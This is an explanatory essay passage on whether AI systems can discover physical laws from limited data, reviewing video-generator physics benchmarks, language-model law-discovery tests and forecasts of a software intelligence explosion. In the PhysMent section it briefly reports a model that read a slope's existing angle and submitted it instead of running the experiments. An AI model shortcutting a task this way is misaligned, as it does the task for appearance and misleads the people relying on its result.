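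The networks' behaviour makes some sense given their training data. If every ball in the training videos moves at a speed between 2.5 and 4, the videos are consistent with a world where balls always move at speeds in that range. A learner will expect the same rule to hold at a speed of 1 only if it prefers universal rules, and more videos from the same range cannot give it that preference.

### Physics tests for newer video generators

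The video generators of 2026 are far larger and have learned from real footage. A common test of their physics is Physics-IQ, which *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles* (2026) introduced. Its 66 filmed experiments cover solids, liquids, light, heat and magnets; one shows a ball rolling into a rubber duck. A generator receives a single image or a short clip and must produce the next five seconds.

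*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) found that about a third of the text prompts were unclear or wrong and that some recordings contained irrelevant movement. It corrected both and changed the scoring. The new score compares generated videos with the recordings on where, when and how strongly things move, and on their pixels. It divides each measure of agreement by the agreement between two recordings of the same experiment. A generator therefore scores 100 if its videos match the recordings as well as a repeat of each experiment would.

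*World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026), published in October, lists recent scores:

| Generator | Score from one image | Score from a clip |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Nano with built-in forecast | 43.6 | 49.5 |
| Cosmos 3 Super | 42.7 | 48.0 |
| MiniMax H3 | 39.8 | 37.7 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 37.3 | 46.5 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 34.8 | – |
| Sora 2 | 26.5 | – |

Cosmos 3 Super has 64 billion parameters, four times as many as Cosmos 3 Nano, and scores 5.4 points higher from an image but only 1.6 points higher from a clip. The version of Nano at the top of the table gained slightly more from a change in design, in which a second network forecasts how a compressed description of the scene will change and the generator learns to correct this forecast as it produces the video. In a separate experiment, this method reached 55.1 with a smaller generator, which had trained on the same experiments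 filmed from another angle.

A generator's score depends on more than how well it reproduces physics, so a score of 43 does not mean that it gets 43 percent of physics right. Rädsch and colleagues found that Sora 2 scored 40.6 in October 2025 and 15.7 with the same prompts in April 2026. Better prompts raised the later score to 26.5, largely by reducing unwanted camera movement. A video can also lose points for showing a physically possible outcome that differs from the recorded one.

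Other tests are easier to pass. *WorldModelBench* (2025) checks for five kinds of physics violation, such as objects that float or pass through each other. Cosmos 3 Nano with the built-in forecast scored 4.82 out of 5 on it, so a generator can avoid most obvious violations and still be bad at predicting how an experiment will unfold. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) gave Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3 scores of 0.95 and 0.98 for showing the right objects, but 0.69 and 0.68 for the physics.

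A generated video can also show the right motion because the prompt described it. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) gives the example of an apple that may fall simply because the prompt described it falling. Rädsch and colleagues wrote their prompts to describe the set-up and what starts the event, but not what happens next.

Models that answer questions about videos have similar weaknesses. *NewtPhys* (Cavada, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 of them and found that they did reasonably well on common-sense questions but struggled with Newtonian physics. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) asked for numerical answers to more than 3,300 questions and found that the models relied more on memorised knowledge than on the video. Such a model might give the acceleration of a falling object as 9.8 metres per second squared even if the video showed a fall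 on the Moon.

### Size, variety and experiment

The networks that Vafa's and Kang's groups trained were tiny by current standards, and larger ones might behave differently. Kang and colleagues found no steady improvement outside the training range as their networks grew fourteenfold, but Cosmos 3 Super is about 200 times larger than the largest network they compared. Its scores don't show whether larger networks do better outside the training range, because the real footage used to train it covers so many speeds, objects and situations that it is hard to tell which tests fall outside that range. Kang and colleagues could tell only because they had made every training video themselves.

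Another objection is that a network trained on a single task has little need to learn a universal law. If it is trained only on planets circling a star, ellipses are enough to predict their motion. Newton's law is more useful because it also covers apples, tides and comets. AI-Newton's 46 experiments also covered varied kinds of motion. A fairer test of transformers might train one network on many kinds of motion and then check whether it applied the same mechanics to all of them.

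Variety may not be enough if the network can only watch. *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles* argues that a model trained on video has great difficulty telling causes from coincidences because, unlike a child playing with toys, it cannot intervene and see what happens. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that current generators capture regularities that accompany physical laws but do not enforce the laws. It leaves open whether watching video can ever be enough or whether a system has to act on the world and observe the results.

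## Can language models find laws they have not read about?

Large language models were trained on text about almost every law that the programs in earlier sections rediscovered, so a model's ability to state one of those laws does not show that it could find a law nobody has written down. Researchers have tried to rule out recall in two ways. Some test models on invented laws that appear in no book. LLM-SRBench did this with fixed data, and newer tests also let the model choose its own experiments. Others train a model only on text from before a discovery and test whether it can make that discovery.

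### What models lose without familiar names

*PHYSGYM* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models depend on recognising a problem, using four versions of each of 97 textbook-style physics problems. The first version described the set-up and gave every variable its meaning and usual symbol. The second replaced the description with the words "Unknown context". The third also removed the meanings, and the fourth also renamed the variables var1, var2 and so on. In every version the model could run up to 100 experiments, choosing the input values and receiving the exact output each time, and eventually had to state the formula.

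| Model | Everything supplied | No description | No meanings either | No names either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 49% | 36% | 31% |
| o4-mini | 63% | 41% | 32% | 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23% | 21% | 22% | 12% |

The formulas and the available data were the same in all four versions, so the drop in success comes from the missing words. The models also needed more data without them. On the problems it solved, Gemini 2.5 Flash used an average of 10.6 experiments with the full description and 20.6 with no names, while o4-mini used 7.2 and 20.1. A short description therefore replaced 10 to 13 experiments on average, and probably more, because the problems the models could still solve without it were likely the easier ones. When a formula had ten or more variables, these two models found it only with the full description.

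The scores in the first column partly measure skill at textbook problems, since a good student could derive many of the answers without an experiment. The scores in the last column measure discovery better, although the hidden formulas still came from ordinary physics. All three models date from 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 would probably do better.

### Altered versions of known laws

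NewtonBench, which Tianshi Zheng and colleagues presented in 2026, alters 12 well-known laws from 12 areas of physics to produce 108 new ones, so recalling the original laws misleads the model. It presents each new law on its own, inside a simple system and inside a complex one, which makes 324 tasks. In a gravity task, for example, the model chooses two masses and a distance and receives the force.

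Suppose the force fell with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2. Doubling the distance would then leave 35 percent of the force rather than 25 percent, so two exact measurements would reveal the change. So few measurements are enough only because the relevant quantities are given. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) notes that NewtonBench supplies them for every task. The complex systems are harder because the altered law only partly determines the outcome.

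*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) reports scores for three small or fast models. The best of them, Muse-Glimmer-30B, found the right form of the law in 67 percent of tasks. It solved 94 percent of the easiest bare equations but only 12.5 percent of the hardest laws inside complex systems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 47 percent of all tasks and Gemini 3.7 Flash 38 percent. When NewtonBench came out, leading models solved about 30 percent of the complex tasks, and even slight noise halved their performance, according to a summary by the designers of a later test.

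Yu and colleagues also tried to improve how the models investigate, using a procedure that records every hypothesis, the observations that support or contradict it, and the model's confidence in it. The model proposes four new hypotheses at a time, picks one using this record, and checks the whole record before submitting an answer. With the same limits on experiments, this raised the scores of Muse-Glimmer-30B to 72 percent, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 61 percent and Gemini 3.7 Flash to 53 percent.

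The procedure helped Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite more with abandoning bad hypotheses than with finding good ones. The share of runs in which the model kept a hypothesis after recognising evidence against it fell from 15.7 to 9.5 percent, while the share in which it searched too narrow a range of hypotheses fell only from 16.9 to 14.8 percent.

### An invented world, from first experiment to final answer

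In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built 22 small simulated worlds with unusual physics, such as forces that fade exponentially, invisible particles, or a space that pushes everything in one direction. They told the model nothing about the laws except that they may differ from ours.

In the world called "oscillator", one particle stays fixed at the centre. The model sets a property of that particle, *p*₁, and a property of a second, moving particle, *p*₂. It also chooses where the second particle starts, how fast it is moving, and when to measure it. The model has up to 16 rounds, each of which can include several experiments. The simulator adds random errors to the measured positions, with a size of about 5 percent relative to the variation in the particles' motion. The hidden law gives the second particle an acceleration towards the centre of

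*a* = 0.80 × (*p*₁/*p*₂) × cos(π*t*/2) / *r*,

where *r* is the distance and *t* the time. The force attracts at first, vanishes after one unit of time, then repels, and completes a cycle every four units.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 first tested a wide range of starting positions and measurement times, and found that velocities rose and fell. In the second round it asked for measurements at much later times. From these it concluded that the force changes with time, and in the third round it used a fitting program to set the constants in a law of that kind. The fit looked right, so it submitted its answer in the fourth round and passed. GPT-5.5 also solved this world, correctly giving the strength as 0.8 × *p*₁/*p*₂, the fall with distance as 1/*r* and the cycle as four time units.

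A second run with Claude Opus 4.7, which differed only in its random seed, failed. From the first round the model guessed a steady 1/*r* attraction, which is how the force looks at short times. It then measured over very short times, requested a fit, which returned an error, and measured over even shorter times. It submitted the steady 1/*r* law in round five.

A little arithmetic shows why the short experiments could not help. Take a particle that starts at rest 8 units from the centre, with *p*₁ equal to *p*₂, so that its initial acceleration is 0.1. As long as it stays close to that distance, it moves inwards by

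(0.1 / *k*²) × (1 − cos *kt*), with *k* = π/2,

whereas a steady force would move it by 0.05*t*². After half a unit of time the two distances are 0.0119 and 0.0125, which noise would make impossible to tell apart. After four units the particle is back where it started, whereas the steady force would have brought it 0.8 units closer. The failed run still had 11 rounds left, and a single later measurement might have corrected it.

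A model passes a world if its law predicts new trajectories with a mean squared error of less than a tenth of their variance and its written explanation scores at least 9 out of 10. Claude Opus 4.6 grades the explanation against a human-written rubric.

The second condition can be too strict. In one world, Qwen3.5 submitted an inverse-square law that predicted new trajectories almost perfectly. Its explanation scored 5 because it did not mention the unusual field equation that produces the force. But in two dimensions, one version of that equation gives exactly an inverse-square force, with a strength close to the one Qwen3.5 fitted. The model may well have had the right formula and failed only because it lacked the right theory behind it.

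Wiemann and colleagues tested 11 models, with five attempts at each world. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26 percent of the worlds on a single attempt and half of all the worlds within five. GPT-5.5 passed 22 percent on a single attempt and 36 percent within five. The best open-weight model, Qwen3.5, passed 4.5 percent and 9 percent. GPT-5.5 did better than Claude Opus 4.7 with a budget of eight or fewer rounds of experiments, but its pass rate stopped improving after four rounds, while Claude Opus 4.7's kept rising up to 16.

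Both leading models did worse when a program placed the particles at random, so choosing their own experiments helped them. It made little difference for the open-weight models.

Every model failed on the worlds with something hidden. One of them contains 20 visible particles and 10 invisible ones that also exert forces. Astronomers solved a similar puzzle in the 1840s when they attributed the irregular motion of Uranus to an unseen planet, Neptune. Neither Claude Opus 4.7 nor GPT-5.5 proposed hidden particles in any run. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration 6.7 times larger than the visible particles could cause, and put it down to noise and chaotic motion.

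Later papers that report scores on DiscoverPhysics give the model some kind of aid. With Yu and colleagues' record of hypotheses, Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 15 percent of worlds on one attempt, compared with 6 percent without it. Yu and colleagues appear to have used only 11 of the 22 worlds, so these figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 keep notes on what had worked in earlier runs. Its average explanation score rose from 0.52 to 0.85 in the oscillator world and from 0.58 to 0.92 in another. However, the earlier runs were in the same two worlds, with the same hidden laws, so the notes could have contained part of the answer. This shows that models can learn from practice, but it doesn't show that they can discover laws from scratch.

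### Enough data but the wrong equations

The most informative results so far come from *Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, November 2026), which includes much stronger models. Its test has 80 simulated systems from 20 areas, including mechanics, chemistry, ecology and networks. A program generates each system at random and, in most areas, rejects any whose equations match one of 300 named laws. The model is told what it can measure and control, but not how many hidden quantities the system has or which instruments record only noise.

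In one of the ecological systems, two populations seem to compete because each feeds on its own hidden resource and depletes the other's. To find this out, a model might add a pulse of one population and measure how quickly the other responds, or run the system until a resource gets low. The model writes each hypothesis as a short program, and a fitting routine sets the constants.

Each experiment uses up part of a model's budget. For each system, Ji and colleagues worked out a set of 8 to 60 experiments that would be enough to fit the true equations, and gave the models 2.5 to 4 times the budget needed for that set. They tested each final program on conditions outside the usual range, on interventions and on much longer runs. For most systems, a program passed if its error was less than a tenth of the system's variation. It did not have to match the true equations, and nearly all the programs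 that passed differed from them in some way.

GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 systems and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. The other seven models, including Grok 4.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3, each solved between 17 and 24. Ji and colleagues also ran conventional methods such as SINDy and PySR on the 64 systems without built-in randomness, giving them up to three data sets for each system. Together these methods solved 14 of the 64, while GPT-6 Astra solved 39 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 31.

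Ji and colleagues then asked whether the failed runs had lacked data. For each of the 490 failures, they took the true equations with the constants left blank and fitted them to the experiments the model had run. The fitted equations passed the tests in 268 cases (55 percent), and in another 180 they passed if the fitting routine started from the right constants. The experiments were inadequate in only 42 cases (9 percent).

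Ji and colleagues also tested models' equations on other models' data. In systems that GPT-6 Astra had solved, its equations passed in 193 of 210 cases with data from models that had failed. The failed models' equations passed in only 11 of 197 cases when fitted to GPT-6 Astra's data.

This supports part of Yudkowsky's case, because a better reasoner could have solved most of these systems with the data that weaker ones had already collected. But Ji and colleagues set the budgets so that the models could always collect enough data, and working scientists have no such guarantee. The webcam video of the apple, for example, does not provide enough data.

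Hidden quantities explain only some of the failures. When Ji and colleagues recorded every hidden quantity and reran 18 systems with four of the models, the number of successful runs rose from 8 to 17 out of 72. The models often identified the relevant variables but wrote the wrong equations for them. Some also relied too heavily on fit to their own data. In one ecological system, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash revised its program and reduced the error on its own data by 76 percent, but the error on the hidden tests rose from 0.29 to 126 because the new equations let a population grow without limit.

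Ji and colleagues also measured how much a known mechanism helps models solve a new system. They built pairs of systems that shared one mechanism but differed in other ways. Models that started with a correct program for the first system solved the second in 15 of 42 runs, while models without one solved it in 5 of 64. When the second system did not contain the first system's mechanism, almost every run failed, with or without the program.

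### Choosing the next experiment

*PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) tests experimental skill using ordinary mechanics, so a model that knows physics has an advantage but still has to take measurements. The test has 105 scenes in a physics simulator, and the model can use 26 tools to push, move or create objects, or to let time pass. In one scene, it has to find the angle at which an object begins to slide down a slope, which means trying several angles and narrowing the range. In one run, a model read the slope's existing angle and submitted that instead.

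Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score, 66.7 percent with 20 turns, up from 29.5 percent with five. GPT-5.5 stayed at about 50 percent however many turns it had. Each scene in the hardest group needed only one physical idea but a long series of dependent measurements. No model solved more than 37 percent of these scenes, and four of the seven models solved fewer than 7 percent.

| Test | What the model has to find | Experiments allowed | Best result |
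|---|---|---|---|
| PhysGym | textbook formulas with the names removed | 100 | 31%, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| NewtonBench | altered versions of 12 known laws | 200 | 72%, Muse-Glimmer-30B with a record of hypotheses |
| DiscoverPhysics | forces in 22 invented worlds | 16 rounds | 26% in one attempt, 50% in five, Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Unsatz | equations of 80 random systems | 2.5 to 4 times a sufficient set | 60%, GPT-6 Astra |
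| PhysMent | answers to questions in ordinary mechanics | 20 turns | 67%, Gemini 3.1 Pro |

These percentages do not rank the tests by difficulty, because different models took them and each test has its own standard for success.

In all these tests, the language model itself chooses what to measure next. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, gives that job to Bayesian statistics and uses the language model (GPT-5.6 Luna) only to suggest equations. The system works in a loop:

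1. A fitting program sets the constants in each candidate equation, and each candidate gets a weight that rises with its fit and falls with its number of constants.
2. The system looks for the experiment on which the leading candidates' predictions differ most, and runs it.
3. If even the best candidate predicts the result badly, the language model sees the data and the current candidates and proposes new ones.

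Suppose two candidate equations for the speed of a chemical reaction are *C*/(1 + *C*) and 0.5√*C*, where *C* is the concentration. At a concentration of 2, they predict 0.67 and 0.71. If measurements have an error of 0.1, one measurement there provides on average about a tenth of a bit of evidence for the correct equation over the other. At a concentration of 25, the predictions are 0.96 and 2.5, and one measurement provides about 170 bits. A well-chosen experiment can therefore provide more evidence than a thousand poorly chosen ones, at least until the rival equation's constants are refitted to include the new result.

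Murphy tested the system on simulated problems in chemistry and medicine. For enzyme reactions with seven adjustable inputs, it started with three measurements and chose 22 more. For 30 virtual diabetes patients it used six experiments per patient, and for simulated neurons it used ten. In each case it predicted the results of new experiments better than the alternatives with the same number of experiments. One alternative was to show the language model all the data and have it predict the results directly.

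The enzyme tests compared Murphy's system with the one described in *LLM-AutoSciLab*, which combines a language model with PySR. An error below 0.05 counts as a pass. After 15 measurements of a reaction with three interacting effects, Murphy's system had an error of 0.033 and the LLM-AutoSciLab system had 0.750. But for a reaction whose speed follows a simple power of the concentration, Murphy's system failed with an error of 0.115, while the LLM-AutoSciLab system passed with 0.018.

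Murphy mainly reports lower error for a given number of experiments, rather than how many experiments the method saves, so the gain is hard to quantify. Ji and colleagues' results suggest that it depends on what the scientist already knows. Once the true equations were known, randomly chosen experiments within the budget were enough to fit the constants in 30 of 44 systems. Choosing experiments carefully probably matters most earlier, when the scientist still needs data to distinguish between rival equations.

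### A model that knows nothing after 1911

In 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different safeguard against recall. The idea, also known as the Einstein test, is to train a model only on data from 1911 or earlier and see whether it can arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Success would be impressive because the law is real and important, and because nobody designed the problem to be solvable.

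The cutoff year matters a great deal because the old text supplies prior structure. By the end of 1911, Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. He had also calculated that the Sun should bend starlight, though by half the correct amount. Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into a single geometry, and Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had published the calculus of curved spaces that Einstein would need. Astronomers had known about the drift in Mercury's orbit for half a century. A model with a 1911 cutoff would still have to connect these pieces and find the field equations, which took Einstein four more years, but this is a much smaller task than deriving the equations from observations of a falling apple. With a 1904 cutoff, the same model would lack most of these pieces.

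The test is also hard to run cleanly. Far less text survives from before 1911 than modern language models train on, so a model trained only on that text would probably be weaker in every respect. A scanned copy of an 1890 book may also include a preface or footnotes written in 1950, which could expose the model to later ideas. Training the model to answer questions can introduce modern ideas too, if the example answers come from people who know what happened later or from models trained on later text.

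Michael Hla has trained a model on text from before 1900, a cutoff that excludes quantum theory and relativity. The wording of a prompt can give such a model much of the answer. Einstein proposed in 1905 that light carries energy in separate packets. Some of the best evidence came from Philipp Lenard, who reported in 1902 that brighter light knocks more electrons out of a metal but does not make them faster. Lenard's result is too late to be in the model's training text, so anyone who wants to test the model on Einstein's proposal has to put that result in the prompt.

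Giving the model a measurement is fair, since Einstein had it too, but choosing which measurement to give is a hint. If physicists in 1905 had a thousand unexplained results, pointing the model to the right one gives it about ten bits of information. Asking whether light might come in definite amounts would give away the idea itself. A person who generates hundreds of answers and picks the most modern-sounding one also adds information without meaning to.

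A vague statement would not be strong evidence in any case. Newton had already suggested that light consists of particles, so a model could repeat that from old books. Einstein's proposal went further and gave a formula for the greatest energy of the electrons,

*E* = *hf* − *W*,

where *f* is the frequency of the light, *h* is Planck's constant and *W* is the energy needed to leave the metal. It predicts a straight line with the same slope for every metal, which Robert Millikan confirmed in 1916. A model that produced this formula from Lenard's result, and stated what to measure next, would have done much more than one that wrote a promising sentence about packets of light.

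### Whether models can invent hypotheses

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models lack the step of inventing hypotheses, which the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called abduction. Deduction works out what a hypothesis implies, and induction tests it against examples, but neither produces the hypothesis. Einstein's data did not contain the idea that gravity is the curvature of space and time, and nobody could have deduced it from Newton's laws.

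Several of the test results fit this view. Wiemann and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to classify 50 failed runs by that model and GPT-5.5. The most common problem was that the model never considered the right kind of law, which happened in 15 runs, including nine of the 20 by GPT-5.5. The failure to consider invisible particles is a clear example, especially because both models' training text must have mentioned dark matter many times.

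Other results suggest that language models are not completely unable to find laws they have not read about. In Murphy's system, the language model only proposes equations. In one of the enzyme problems, the existing candidates fitted badly after 15 measurements, and the model then proposed an equation that sharply reduced the error. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of Ji and colleagues' randomly generated systems, whose equations it could not have looked up. In both studies, however, the models could use familiar parts. Murphy's system began with nine standard mechanisms, and Ji and colleagues supplied a language with a fixed list of functions.

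Zahavy's argument therefore depends on what counts as inventing a hypothesis. If it means combining known parts in a new way, current models can do it, though unreliably. If it means introducing a concept that the available language cannot express, none of these tests measures it, because a test needs a known answer and a way to write it down. There may also be no sharp line between the two. Solomonoff's ideal predictor doesn't need to invent anything, because it starts with every computable theory. A real machine has to find the right theory in limited time, and a model that searches better might progress from the first kind of invention to the second without gaining any new ability.

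## Where do forecasts of a fast takeoff depend on learning from little data?

Even the best models cannot reliably discover invented laws. Most forecasts of a fast takeoff do not depend on that ability, because they predict that AI will improve AI before it transforms the other sciences. The two stages need different data, so a forecast can be right about only one of them.

In the first stage, AI systems design and test better AI software inside data centres. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion if it makes progress accelerate without more hardware. Because the systems are studying software, most of the measurements are test scores of newly trained networks. An AI can take these measurements itself, repeat them, and run as many at once as its processors allow.

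In the second stage, AI advances sciences that study things outside the computer. As with the falling apple, reasoning cannot replace a measurement nobody has made. A materials scientist has to make an alloy before measuring how it cracks, and a doctor has to wait to see whether a drug damages the liver.

How quickly one stage leads to the next depends on data efficiency. A machine could become excellent at AI research through millions of cheap measurements, but it would transform chemistry quickly only if it also learned a lot from each expensive measurement.

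### How much more data machines need than people

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, made a rough comparison of how much language people and AI models learn from. Someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood. Leading language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens learns from 50,000 times as much as a person, and one trained on 200 trillion learns from a million times as much.

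Physical skills show a similar gap. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data for their self-driving cars, even if the teenager's sixteen years of everyday experience count as training. A person can learn to operate a robot arm remotely within hours, but robots trained on millions of hours of recorded demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended tasks.

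One objection is that evolution trained people for billions of years before they were born. Patel answers that the human genome is too small to store a trained network. It has about three billion letters, which fit into 750 megabytes (Patel's figure is higher, at 3 gigabytes), while a leading model takes up terabytes. Patel thinks evolution instead supplied good settings and goals for learning. These are still prior structure, but they contain remarkably little information compared with the amount of data they seem to save.

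Another objection is that people also learn from sight and touch. Counting sensory input raises a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which cuts the gap to roughly a thousandfold. But people born blind or deaf miss much of this input and are just as intelligent, so Patel doubts that it explains the difference.

Larger networks also need less data, so one might hope to close the gap by building bigger ones. Patel tested this with the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to language models in 2022:

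error = *c* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training data, and *c*, *A* and *B* are constants. When a company splits its computing budget between *N* and *D* in the best way, the second term is 0.28/0.34, or 82 percent, as large as the third. An infinitely large network would remove the second term, so the third could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the error. The data could then shrink by a factor of

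1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5,

which Patel rounds to ten. People are ahead by a factor of thousands at least, so they must learn in a different way.

Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game, and improved almost as much as people did. These models had already trained on far more text than any person reads, so the result only concerns how quickly they learn one more skill, though a scientist with a new instrument has to do the same.

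Patel does not conclude that automation will stall. A company can train a model once, very inefficiently, and spread the cost over billions of sessions, which works well for common tasks. For work that keeps presenting new problems, the companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers make learning more efficient. Patel leaves open whether systems that learn so inefficiently could do that research.

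### Can inefficient learners design an efficient one?

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, starts from the point at which a company would make as much progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. It argues that AI at that point would probably still need far more examples than a person to learn something new, but would compensate with speed, knowledge and numbers.

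Forethought expects the software intelligence explosion to produce a method of learning that needs no more data than a person does. The human brain shows that such a method is possible. AI researchers might find a better way to train networks from scratch, improve how models learn within a session, have models generate practice material from a few real examples, or search for entirely new approaches. Forethought is unsure that training from scratch will ever need as little data as people do, but expects some combination of these approaches to work.

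The first stage could run short of data before it got that far. Forethought is not worried about the amount of data, because better AI software gets the same ability from less computation and data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. It considers two other problems more serious.

A fast takeoff could be slowed by what has been called the "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs. If an AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist for it. The AI could write a paper and add it to the next model's training data, but a model that needs many examples will learn little from a single paper. AIs doing research might therefore match people at using existing techniques but be worse than people at using techniques the AIs invent. They could write thousands of varied examples of a new technique,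 but this takes computing power, and models often learn less from such material than from human writing.

The other problem is a ceiling on the quality of human data. Companies now pay experts to demonstrate their work step by step, and build exercises in which a model must reproduce real software. These methods transfer skills that people already have. To go further, an AI would have to think at length to produce better demonstrations than any it has seen, or invent exercises harder than any existing software. Forethought considers this slower but possible, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. It also notes that training data in many fields are already close to the ceiling. If progress in those fields has not slowed, the ceiling probably has little effect.

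Forethought expects these problems to delay the explosion without stopping it, and would be surprised if they more than doubled its length. Suppose successive generations of AI would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months. If data problems made each generation take 50 percent longer, the times would be 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress would still accelerate. This conclusion depends on the slowdown staying about the same for each generation. If the slowdown factor doubled each time, from 1.5 to 3 to 6, every generation would take 18 months.

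The paradigm tax is plausibly a constant handicap, since every new technique starts out with no textbooks about it, and the tax disappears once AI can learn from a single paper. The handicap from data quality is less certain to stay constant, because answers may become harder to check as the problems get harder. Forethought itself thinks data could cause significant delays before the explosion. Programs are plentiful, but there are few records of how researchers judge which experiments to run, and companies may have to collect examples for each part of the job.

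### From computer tasks to the physical world

A learning method developed inside a data centre would help other sciences only if it also worked in those fields. Forethought distinguishes a trained network, which often fails outside its training data, from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but DeepMind used the same method, AlphaZero, to train networks for both games. Engineers designed the transformer for text and now also use it for images, sound and robots. The human brain, which evolved on the savanna, can also learn string theory.

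These examples show that one method can work in many fields, but most of them do not show that it needs little data in each. AlphaZero was given the exact rules and played millions of games against itself, each of which took very little compute. The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on 10 million solar systems predicted orbits well but did not learn the gravitational force. A chemist with fifty samples needs a method that can still learn from little data when applied to a new field.

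Methods that learn from little data have often relied on built-in assumptions that suited the problem. AI Feynman, for example, did much better on equations from physics than on arbitrary formulas, which seldom had the symmetries it looked for. A method tuned on programming and mathematics might come to rely on exact answers and unlimited attempts. In a laboratory, instruments are noisy and some quantities are hidden, and none of the models Wiemann and colleagues tested successfully handled hidden particles.

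The brain is Forethought's best example, because people learn new subjects from little data. But the brain evolved among physical objects and later proved useful for abstract ones, while a method developed in a data centre would have to move from abstract tasks to physical ones. Forethought answers that evolution didn't select the brain for generality, whereas AI companies can test for it. They could develop a method on some computer tasks, try it on very different ones, such as an unfamiliar game or an old government database, and keep only what works on both. They could also include a few real-world tasks. These tests would reveal a method that works only on code, but success with a database would be weak evidence that a method can learn from a noisy instrument.

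Even an AI that learns efficiently needs data. Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have 300 years of experience of that job. Companies might refuse to share such records, but Forethought expects competition to reduce their resistance. It guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to do most work within a year of the software intelligence explosion.

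This calculation fits established jobs better than research. Video of 1,000 chemists would teach an AI how they work and what they found, but it would not contain the result of an experiment none of them ran.

One reader of an earlier essay, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, commented that nobody gets better at chemistry by playing with graphics processors. The essay's author replied that AI could pool its experience. If a field needs 1,000 experiments to advance by one step, a human expert might take part in ten of them, while every copy of an AI could learn from all 1,000. The commenter accepted much of this but argued that a sense of which experiments are worth running goes out of date as a field moves, so the AI would need a steady supply of new experiments. Pooling helps an AI learn more from the 1,000 experiments but doesn't remove the need to run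 them.

### When computing power limits the experiments

The first stage also needs experiments, and in AI research these use computing power. If the number of processors stays fixed, extra researchers may end up waiting for them. The same essay examines this objection with a formula that economists use for labour and machinery:

*Y* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *L* is the amount of research labour and *K* is the amount of computing power, all relative to today. The substitution parameter ρ describes how well labour and computing power can replace each other. If ρ is negative, they replace each other only partly. As *L* then grows without limit, *L*^ρ shrinks to zero, and with *K* fixed at 1 the pace approaches

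(½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(−1/ρ).

A value of −0.4 gives 2^2.5, so with today's computing power, an unlimited number of perfect researchers could make software progress only about 5.7 times faster. The −0.4 comes from a study of American manufacturing that Epoch AI had cited when raising this objection.

The imaginary five-year project from the first section, split evenly between thinking and experiments, corresponds to a ρ of −1, which has a ceiling of 2. The next table gives the pace for other values of ρ.

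| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |

The essay gives reasons to doubt that a figure from factories applies to AI research. Economists estimated the figure from cases where the ratio of labour to machinery varied by about a factor of two, but an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by thousands or more. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. If so, improving the existing staff alone would speed up progress by more than the supposed ceiling allows.

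Factories also reorganise over time. New machines add little to a crowded workshop until someone rearranges the work, and long-run estimates of ρ are closer to zero than short-run ones. Fast-thinking AIs might reorganise their research in days or weeks.

The author's most important reply is that computing power matters only because researchers need it to run experiments. If AI software becomes ten times more efficient, the same processors can run ten times as many experiments of a given quality. *K* then rises to 10, and the ceiling for a ρ of −0.4 rises from 5.7 to 57.

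A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and that these experiments grow along with the models. The author points out that progress has not slowed over the past decade, even though such experiments have probably become scarcer because the largest runs have grown faster than the total supply of computing power.

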